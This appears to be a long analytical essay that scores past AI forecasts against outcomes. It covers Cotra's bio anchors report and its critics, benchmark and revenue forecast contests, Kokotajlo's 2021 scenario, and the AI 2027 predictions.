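Six years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander, who had by then co-written the *AI 2027* scenario, reviewed Cotra's inputs. He judged Cotra "pretty close" on spending and the price of computing. Cotra had left out the trend towards longer training runs. The largest mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the later estimate was 200%, or tripling each year.

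Most of that estimate rested on one study of how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. The requirement had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers couldn't tune their methods directly to it as they can to a narrow test. This adjustment accounts for about a third of the error (on a logarithmic scale). The rest came from the study itself. Later work found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

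Cotra had warned readers that this was the input she had researched least. A reader commenting on her 2022 revision, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, when newer data pointed to one year. Keeping the old figure would have been an example of Ascher's assumption drag. According to Alexander, Cotra had by then moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

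How far did the wrong inputs move the date? Astral Codex Ten suggests that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones, and cites Crox's recalculation, which gives about 2030. But Crox changed the threshold as well. He worked with a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which built on Cotra's and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. These are the dates it gave for AI that could do essentially all economic work:

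| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in computing and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower threshold | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |
| Both, mean of a central, an aggressive and a conservative scenario | 2030 |

Changing the threshold moved the date more than changing the growth rate did. Crox cut the threshold from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ operations, a factor of 5,000. At the original growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, the formula above gives a shift of 9.3 years, close to the model's eight years.

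That new threshold is the less certain of the two corrections. Crox derived it from a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which he says is "hard to ground empirically". The faster growth rate comes from measurements, though those are disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree on a halving time of six to eight months. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates from models of 2023 to 2025 that the computing needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Matching a model that someone else has built may be much easier than surpassing it, so this figure can't simply replace the factor of three in Cotra's report.

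None of these reviews can score the 2052 date itself, because transformative AI has not arrived. Alexander judged the date 20 years too late by comparing it with newer forecasts. However, the error in the forecast's estimate of algorithmic progress has been observed, and it did make the date later.

### What critics caught in advance

Some readers saw the problem early. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every 1.3 to 1.6 years, lowered the estimate of the computing power needed, and gave less weight to evolution and the genome. The median moved from 2052 to 2036, or to 2032 in a more aggressive version. His only change that favored later dates was to assume slower hardware progress, and he later withdrew it because he had overlooked the gains from chips that do less precise arithmetic.

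Matthew Barnett made the same hardware objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* and concluded that the forecast date was too early. He gave an 80% chance that the report's hardware milestones were too optimistic, but Cotra's price forecast has held up well so far. Barnett also argued that the final distribution was too narrow, because Cotra used a wide range for the computing needed but single numbers for prices, spending and algorithms. That criticism has held up better, and Hobbhahn agreed with it. A range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on early dates as well as late ones.

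A 2022 forecasting tournament suggests that people's dates depend little on inputs like these. Superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting contests, estimated the price of computing and future spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put those numbers into Cotra's model and got a chance of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070. The median superforecaster's direct estimate was 3.75%. Their views on prices and spending don't explain the lower figure, though they may have had good reasons to reject Cotra's threshold or her whole approach.

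A forecaster could also adjust the inputs until the date sounds reasonable. A commenter under the Astral Codex Ten review suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in the 2050s, and that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have changed something else to keep the date there. Alexander replied that she had only one usable study of algorithmic progress, which left little room for choice. The commenter pointed out that in her 2022 revision she had found about five other ways to bring the date forward. Nobody can settle this from the report alone. Forecasters could help by committing to their inputs before calculating the date.

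### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that better inputs would not fix the method. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at that level of knowledge. Only available computing follows a trend that anyone can extrapolate, and ignorance of either of the other two is enough to make the predicted date unreliable.

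His main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, predicted that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, very close to Moravec's prediction, but human-level AI did not arrive when he expected.

In the dialogue, an imaginary Moravec says that being wrong by a factor of 100 would shift the date by only about seven years, which matches the formula if computing grows about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, Moravec's computing requirement would have to be too low by a factor of about 500,000 to explain a 20-year delay. Part of the gap is that he counted the computing needed to run a mind but not to train one. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody in 2008 knew how to build such a mind, however large the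 computer.

Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had commissioned Cotra's work, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report was meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it. He argued that by the time someone can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, someone will have done so or found a cheaper method, so new methods could only bring the date forward. Cotra treated her median as a central estimate only because she thought other obstacles, such as a lack of data or slow regulatory approval, might offset the effect of new methods.

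The argument works only if brute force works. Yudkowsky doubted it, and expected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He was wrong about this. As Astral Codex Ten notes, larger training runs kept producing better models in a fairly regular way. But Yudkowsky also expected human-level AI well before 2050, because he thought people would look for new methods if the existing one was too slow. Current forecasts also put human-level AI well before 2050, although progress has come mostly from the scaling he thought would fail.

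*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) gives him more credit. It says he had warned about just the kind of change that came from 2024, when the technique of letting a model do more computing while it answers a question spread. A commenter replied that the technique was worth about two years of progress and did not change the main trend.

The same article objects to averaging the anchors. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing, each with some random error, but not when one of them has no connection with the answer, and nematode worms account for most of the activity in the evolution anchor. Alexander defends averaging by arguing that keeping only the most plausible anchor hardly changes the median. That is a fair point, but the extreme anchors still affect how much probability falls on very early and very late dates, which is often what planners need to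 know.

Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. Most people at the time thought it was nowhere close, so Moravec will have been closer than they were if it arrives within a few decades of those dates. By this standard, a forecast can miss by 20 years and still be useful, though a student choosing a career or a government planning a law may need a more accurate one.

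### Too soon, then too late

Simon, Good and Moravec all predicted dates that were too early. So did the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who said in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. In the 2016 survey, some dates for the milestones due by 2023 were too early and some were too late, and the date for mathematics was about four decades too late. Since 2022, researchers' dates for the milestones that AI has reached have mostly been too late, and AI has often taken less than half the predicted time.

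Correcting a forecast by the size of an earlier forecast's error can make it worse. Computer chess took four times as long as Simon predicted. If a forecaster in 2022 had therefore multiplied every horizon by four, the survey's estimate of 15 years for AI to prove publishable theorems would have become 60 years, or 2082. It actually took about four years. Dividing the survey's estimate by four would have been almost exactly right, but the same correction to Simon's forecast would have put a computer chess champion in 1960.

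The mistakes had different causes, so the same correction can't fix both. Simon and Moravec underestimated what human-level performance would require. Cotra's report used a rate of progress in algorithms that was far too slow, and Hobbhahn could improve on it within two years by looking at newer data. Nobody could have checked Simon's assumptions that way in 1957, because there was no comparable record of progress in AI.

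## Forecasts of AI benchmarks, compute and revenue, scored so far

Researchers and companies regularly publish AI test scores and revenue figures, and people have used these to score many forecasts. Most of the forecasts looked about a year ahead, and few looked more than three. Their scores are good evidence of how well people keep up with fast change, but much weaker evidence of how accurate forecasts for the 2040s will be.

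### Two contests on test scores

A *benchmark* is a set of test problems that researchers use to compare AI models. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores on two benchmarks a year ahead. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from contests for strong high-school students. Cotra and Kelsey Piper give the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The superforecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. They expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7% to 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best score reached 50%.

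Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. His next forecasts, made in mid-2022 for July 2023, were much better. The results fell near the middle of his predicted ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

A larger tournament began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The superforecasters' estimates of computing prices, which the previous section put into Cotra's model, came from this tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes, none of them more than about three years ahead. Four were about AI test results. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

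| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast, the Brier scores are 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But AI progressed quickly in all four cases, so the group that expected faster progress was bound to look better.

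Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, but there their optimism made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' 32 times. The AI experts' greater accuracy on AI might therefore reflect a general tendency of experts to expect a lot from their own field.

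Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a baseline that assumed no change or one that assumed the trend would continue. These baselines were hard to beat because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend baseline.

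The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. A good score on these questions is therefore little help in deciding whose view of the long-term future to trust.

### The expert panel

Since June 2025, the same institute has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month through *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), which had 339 experts in its first report. Todd joined in August 2025 and has since compared his own and other people's forecasts with the results.

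Three of the panel's questions cover hard tests of AI ability: FrontierMath, whose problems might take a mathematics PhD student several days; LiveCodeBench Pro, which has difficult programming problems; and the METR time horizon at an 80% success rate.

| Question | Horizon | Public | Experts | Todd | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | About 5 years | 50% | 75% | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
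| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | About 1 year | – | 14% | 23% | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| METR time horizon at the end of 2026 | About 8 months | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecasts were off by the widest margin. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and AI passed that level about four years early. Todd expected the score to reach 90% by 2030, but to be only 32% at the end of 2026. It was already about 40% at the end of 2025.

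The programming question is less reliable than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. According to a reader's comment, that was five problems out of 15. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three in total. The experts' forecast was still far too low, but on such a small test two or three problems can make the difference between a good forecast and a bad one.

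The panel forecast the METR time horizon between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR published 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the year-end forecasts had almost come true before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives a median date for an eight-hour time horizon of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' two answers fit together badly, because they imply more than one doubling in eight months, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, and then little more than one in the four years to the end of 2030, from 3.4 to 8 hours. The experts seem to have expected the trend to slow sharply as soon as the year ended.

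Todd found that only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

### A survey with better results

People who followed AI closely did better in a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Around the start of 2025 it asked 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on X, for forecasts about the end of that year. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

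| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (1 = expert solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

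OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score to about 72%. Some respondents answered before the survey showed the new figures.

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, and the forecasters' written explanations suggest two reasons. Some forecasters reasoned that the test was hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The second mistake was about company behavior, even though the question looked purely technical.

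Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

Cotra came third in the survey. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low on AI companies' revenue. She notes that this is the opposite of the usual view, which is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

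### Why a score can miss while the trend holds

Test scores can't rise above 100%, so even steady improvement in ability produces an S-shaped curve. It helps to convert a score $p$ into odds:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the odds that a model solves a typical problem quadruple every six months. A score that starts at 2% then goes to 8%, 25%, 57%, 84% and 95%. Although the odds grow at a constant rate, the score gains about 6 points in the first six-month period, 32 in the third and 11 in the last. Extending a straight line through the first two scores gives a forecast of about 30% for the final score, while extending one through the middle two gives a forecast above 100%.

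Todd made the first of these mistakes. He hadn't fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%.

The S-shape also affects how accurate a forecast looks. The AI Digest forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only 7 points too high, but near the top of the curve a given improvement adds fewer points. If improvement is measured by the logarithm of the odds, the respondents expected about twice as much as occurred on SWE-bench Verified (counting from o3's 72%) and about half as much as occurred on Cybench. By this measure the two forecasts were about equally wrong, although the Cybench forecast missed by 20 points.

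Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on the starting point. The best score was 2% in early December 2024 and about 41% a year later, so the odds rose by a factor of 34. At the same rate, the score would have been about 90% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%. A forecaster who started a few weeks later, from o3's 24%, would have seen the odds little more than double over 2025 and forecast about 55% for September 2026. This comparison is made in hindsight, and nobody at the time could have been sure which starting point was better.

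In other cases the trend itself changed. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. The faster rate continued, and those forecasts were too low. His compromise was reasonable, because a year of data is very little for estimating a growth rate. As with technology costs, most of the uncertainty comes from the estimated rate.

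Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his later forecasts were more accurate. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 suggest that the problem isn't fully solved. In January the longest METR time horizon at a 50% success rate was 4 hours 49 minutes. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and by early March she considered it clearly too low.

She has done better so far on an index from Epoch AI that combines 37 benchmarks and has no upper limit. It was at 154 in January, and she forecast 169 for December. In mid-August, the AI Futures Project used a current value of 161, about two points below a straight line between those figures. A combined index should be easier to extrapolate than a single test, since it doesn't flatten out when one test becomes too easy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests that were meant to stay hard for years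 now become too easy in months.

Cotra also made ten predictions without a score attached, in five fields. In each field, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported that AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, somewhat ahead in video games, and roughly on schedule in video and practical organisation. Several AI systems had a perfect score at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, but there was no sign of one organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching the tasks 30–50% faster than she had expected. She added that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

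### Computing power and the cost of training

Forecasts of compute are harder to score because AI companies publish little about how they train their models. The clearest failure is from the 2022 tournament, where experts and superforecasters both predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. In 2023, Cotra and Piper judged this far too low and expected a run costing over $1 billion by 2025.

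Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario covering the next five years, a year before the tournament. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists two of its numerical claims among those that held up: that AI revenue would be enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, and that the largest training run in 2024 would use around $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. So the lower end of the tournament's forecast for 2030 was out of date by about 2023.

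A reader of Cotra and Piper's post looked up how the tournament had reached its figure. The experts' first estimates were much higher than the superforecasters' and more accurate, but the experts lowered them after the two groups discussed the question. The superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

The cost of a training run is more like the number of solar panels people install than the price of a panel, because it depends on how much companies decide to spend. A forecaster who knows exactly how fast chips are getting cheaper can still get that cost badly wrong.

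### Revenue

Revenue is a useful test of the two forms of the hypothesis. It has a steep upward trend, so the trend form implies that forecasters should predict it fairly well. But it depends on how many people and firms will pay for AI, so the technical form implies that forecasters should do worse on revenue than on test scores.

Most of these forecasts use *annualised revenue*, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. All the forecasts in this table turned out too low.

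| Forecaster | Forecast for | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 1 year | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Cotra | The same | 1 year | $17bn | $30.5bn |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI, end of 2025 | 8 months | $18bn | About $20bn |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company, September 2026 | 17 months | $38bn | About $65bn (Anthropic) |
| Superforecasters, as reported by Todd | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Not stated | $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

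Part of the AI Digest error came from an outdated starting figure. Respondents saw a combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion for the three companies, but the OpenAI part of this was from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure they saw. The same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion, which removes about half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose 4.8-fold in 2025 and many respondents had two- to threefold growth in mind.

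Cotra had also misread the question as asking for total revenue for the year. The mistake mattered little because she had reached her answer by multiplying the figure provided.

These results only weakly support the technical form. The same forecasters were nearly right about two benchmarks but wrong about revenue by a factor of almost two. On a logarithmic scale, however, they predicted about two-thirds of the growth in revenue and half of the improvement on Cybench, so revenue was no harder to forecast than the technical question they did worst on.

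More surprisingly, even people who expected very fast AI progress made revenue forecasts that were too low. AT&T made the opposite mistake when it expected far too many people to buy its Picturephone, and critics of AI often say that forecasters overestimate in the same way. The revenue forecasts may have been too low because forecasters had little to extrapolate from. Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because good data on them is scarce.

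A prominent forecast in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which sketched annualised AI revenue of about $100 billion, looked too high for a while. In 2026, *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* judged that actual revenue was well behind, since the most generous estimate in March was about $60 billion. A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. The forecast's accuracy now depends on the exact date and on whether the figure was for one company or several.

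The next error could be in the other direction. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 is $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high. Cotra's is $110 billion, which looks too low. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index, or about tenfold a year at the rate the index is now rising. It expects growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year. Errors in growth rates compound over time. If a forecaster expects revenue to grow threefold a year and it grows 4.8-fold, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and about ten after five.

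### How fast reality is moving compared with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* includes enough numerical predictions for its authors to measure how far reality has fallen behind the scenario. They call this measure the pace of progress. A pace of 1 means a quantity is changing as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached it by October, after about six months, so its pace was roughly a third.

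The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, found an overall pace of about 65%. The separate measures varied widely:

- OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario.
- Growth in computing was mostly on pace, but probably no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%.
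- *Uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of developing AI software, was far behind.

The low score for uplift, 17%, is partly an effect of the method. After the scenario came out, METR ran an experiment in which software developers took longer when they could use AI tools. The forecasters then lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025, so the calculation showed hardly any progress, although they believe there was a lot. One of them explains in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the score mostly reflects their revised view of the level of uplift, not of how fast it was growing.

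The score for METR time horizons also depends on the comparison. The horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph they had published, which contained an error.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. The authors grouped 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because the seven predictions about computing then carry more weight. The authors preferred categories because they are less uncertain about how much computing companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That reason is sensible, but a reader who disagreed could use the same data to argue that events are almost on schedule.

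In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate to 70–90%, with 75% as the central figure. They had also changed the list of predictions, so the increase doesn't show that AI sped up by ten points relative to the scenario. They dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been slow, and the predictions about late-2025 computing. The largest error in the new list was about how much the public cares about AI.

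The authors also use the pace to forecast dates. If the ratio stays constant, a company would reach the Automated Coder milestone in mid-2027 at 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%. But in the scenario, progress accelerates sharply during 2027 because AI takes over AI research. Revenue and test scores from 2025 and 2026 can show whether the world is on course to reach that point, but not whether the acceleration would follow.

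## Forecasts of AI's use, economic effects and politics, scored so far

*AI 2027* also makes claims about jobs, governments and public opinion, which no benchmark can settle. If such claims have a worse record than claims about test scores, that could be because different people made them. Comparing claims within a single forecast avoids this problem, because the same people made them all at the same time and with the same information.

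### A 2021 story about 2026

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He described 2022, assumed that his description would come true, described 2023 on that basis, and continued in the same way up to 2026. He fully expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. These are some of its main claims:

| Claim | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
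| Companies turn language models into chatbots by 2022 | Capability, timing | Right |
| By 2025 models write notes to themselves and work in teams before answering | Capability, timing | Right |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025 | Capability, timing | Happened in 2022 |
| Developers create AI assistants by training language models on games | Capability | Wrong method |
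| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Trend, timing | Wrong |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots in 2026 | Use | Too low |
| AI has not accelerated GDP growth by 2026 | Use | Right |
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls, by 2024 | Political, timing | Began in 2022 |
| Laws against AI propaganda are patchy in 2026 | Political | Right |
| AI propaganda is far more powerful by 2026 | Use, political | Mostly wrong |
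| The internet splits into ideological territories by 2026 | Use, political | Wrong |

The first two rows are impressive, because in 2021 the leading models could do little more than continue text. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he kept asking what the obvious next step would be. Developers could teach a text predictor to hold a conversation, then let it write at length before answering, then have several copies check one another's work. He says he was rather lucky to get the exact years right.

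Kokotajlo wrongly expected developers to train models on games, and imagined assistants that would play video games with their owners. Companies instead trained models on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He thinks a rough calculation of costs and revenue would have exposed this mistake, because processing video is expensive and a chatbot that plays Minecraft wouldn't bring in much more money.

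The story's largest error is about propaganda. In it, political campaigns, governments and technology companies use AI to learn which messages change people's opinions. By 2026 most people stay within one of four online territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. A Christian coalition has its own email, social network and payment system.

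Kokotajlo told Collier that his forecast about propaganda was basically wrong. In 2021 he thought that many technology companies leaned left and moderated online discussion accordingly. He expected AI to make this moderation more effective and conservatives to build their own systems in response. But companies came to moderate less, and some began supporting Donald Trump. Elon Musk bought Twitter, and many left-wing users stayed on it. Kokotajlo had extrapolated a trend here too, but it was a short one that nobody had measured, and it reversed.

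Nobody knows exactly how wrong Kokotajlo was about AI propaganda. He thinks its real effect could be anything from negligible to as large as in his story, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. The story also mentions in passing political campaigns before "Harris' election", a forecast that is easier to check and was wrong, since Trump won in 2024.

### An independent grading

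In early 2025 an independent grader marked every claim about 2022, 2023 and 2024 that seemed meaningful enough to check:

| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

(The grader's own totals were 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which don't match the rows. The bottom line here is the sum of the rows.)

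The longer horizon probably explains some of the decline, but the subject changed too. The passage on 2022 is nearly all about technology and products, while much of the passage on 2024 is about propaganda and censorship. The grader had the impression that technical claims were right more often than claims about society, but didn't give separate hit rates for the two.

These marks are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, worked mostly from intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who would soon publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Other judges could reasonably disagree. For example, the story predicted that companies wouldn't train anything substantially bigger in 2024. The grader called this one of its most impressive predictions, but Collier listed it among the things that didn't happen, because companies had trained some bigger models that year.

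Alexander, another coauthor of *AI 2027*, was more generous. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then noted that the predicted propaganda had not appeared and that the dates for Diplomacy and chip controls were wrong.

Nardo uses the story as the main evidence that AI forecasters have a much better record on capabilities than on politics, geopolitics and culture. Nardo lists five hits and four misses, and describes the hits as mostly technical and the misses as mostly political or cultural. But all four misses are about propaganda, censorship and persuasion, and they depend on much the same assumption, so they are closer to one error than to four. Nardo also leaves out political claims that held up, namely the conflict over chips and the patchy laws.

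Some of the five hits weren't purely technical either. One was that AI companies would earn enough to pay for their training runs, which depended on customers. Another was that chatbots would start to talk about their feelings and companies would control what they said, which is at least as much about culture as technology. Kokotajlo was good at predicting what companies would build and whether people would use it, but bad at predicting how it would change public debate. Wise found a similar gap between predictions of technologies and predictions of their effects. Kokotajlo's record doesn't show that every kind of political claim fails.

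### The claim that open models would fade

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". A grading of eight of the essay's predictions two years later found three on track, one wrong, and four open or too early to judge. The three on track were about what models can do, how fast effective compute grows, and how much companies invest. The wrong one was that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fade because the leading companies would keep their best methods secret.

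By mid-2026, open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were about three to six months behind the best closed ones, and much cheaper. Aschenbrenner wanted the US to protect the leading companies' methods and trained models like state secrets, so that it would keep a lasting lead over China. If Chinese companies can catch up within months, these measures gain the US much less time.

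The grade is open to dispute because the best models are still closed, and one critic thought the open ones were much further behind than the grading suggested. The grader promised to change the grade if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models. The claim is also hard to classify, because it depends on how easily technical knowledge spreads and on whether companies choose to give their models away.

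Aschenbrenner's most clearly political prediction is that the US government will start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. That deadline hasn't passed, so we can't yet tell from the essay whether he is worse at predicting politics than technology.

### China and the Pentagon in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's later scenario, AI 2027, makes a more specific political forecast for an earlier date. In its chapter on mid-2026, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research. Companies immediately begin sharing information, and over the next year the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent, a fictional company. Almost half of China's AI computing power is already working for this group, and more than 80% of new chips go to a single site. In the summary on the scenario's website, all new chips go there.

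By mid-2026, almost the opposite had happened. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, described price wars, companies hiring away one another's researchers, and more than 30 provincial governments backing rival firms. In May, for example, DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its newest model by 75%. Lin sees Beijing as active, citing its latest five-year plan, which calls for "extraordinary measures" towards technological self-reliance, but argues that the government has struggled to impose order on some 5,100 AI firms.

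Competition seems to have grown since then. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry are developing language models from scratch. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October with backing from Tencent, another AI developer.

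The merger in the scenario isn't complete until mid-2027, and China could have taken the first steps in secret. Still, companies about to share their methods and chips would have little reason to compete so hard for customers and staff.

The scenario did better on American politics. It has the US Defense Department begin contracting directly with the leading AI company during 2026. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) notes that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The scenario also has the government threaten to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to concentrate AI resources. The Pentagon did threaten to use that law in early 2026, but it wanted to make Anthropic remove safety restrictions from its models.

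Another of FutureSearch's parallels is weaker. In the scenario, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions inside the leading company. In reality, the Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a judge blocked the decision. A reader in 2025 could not have predicted this from the scenario. FutureSearch had contributed to the original timeline forecasts and chose its parallels after the events. It admits in the article that a story is hard to score for accuracy.

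A tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* seems to contradict Nardo. In spring 2026 its author counted 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and 22 as impossible to judge so far. The author thought most capability predictions were late, while those about safety, security and governance were often on time or early. But the best example of an early one was that an Anthropic model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, which is a capability even though the tracker counts it as a security prediction. Moving it to the capability group would shrink the apparent advantage of political claims.

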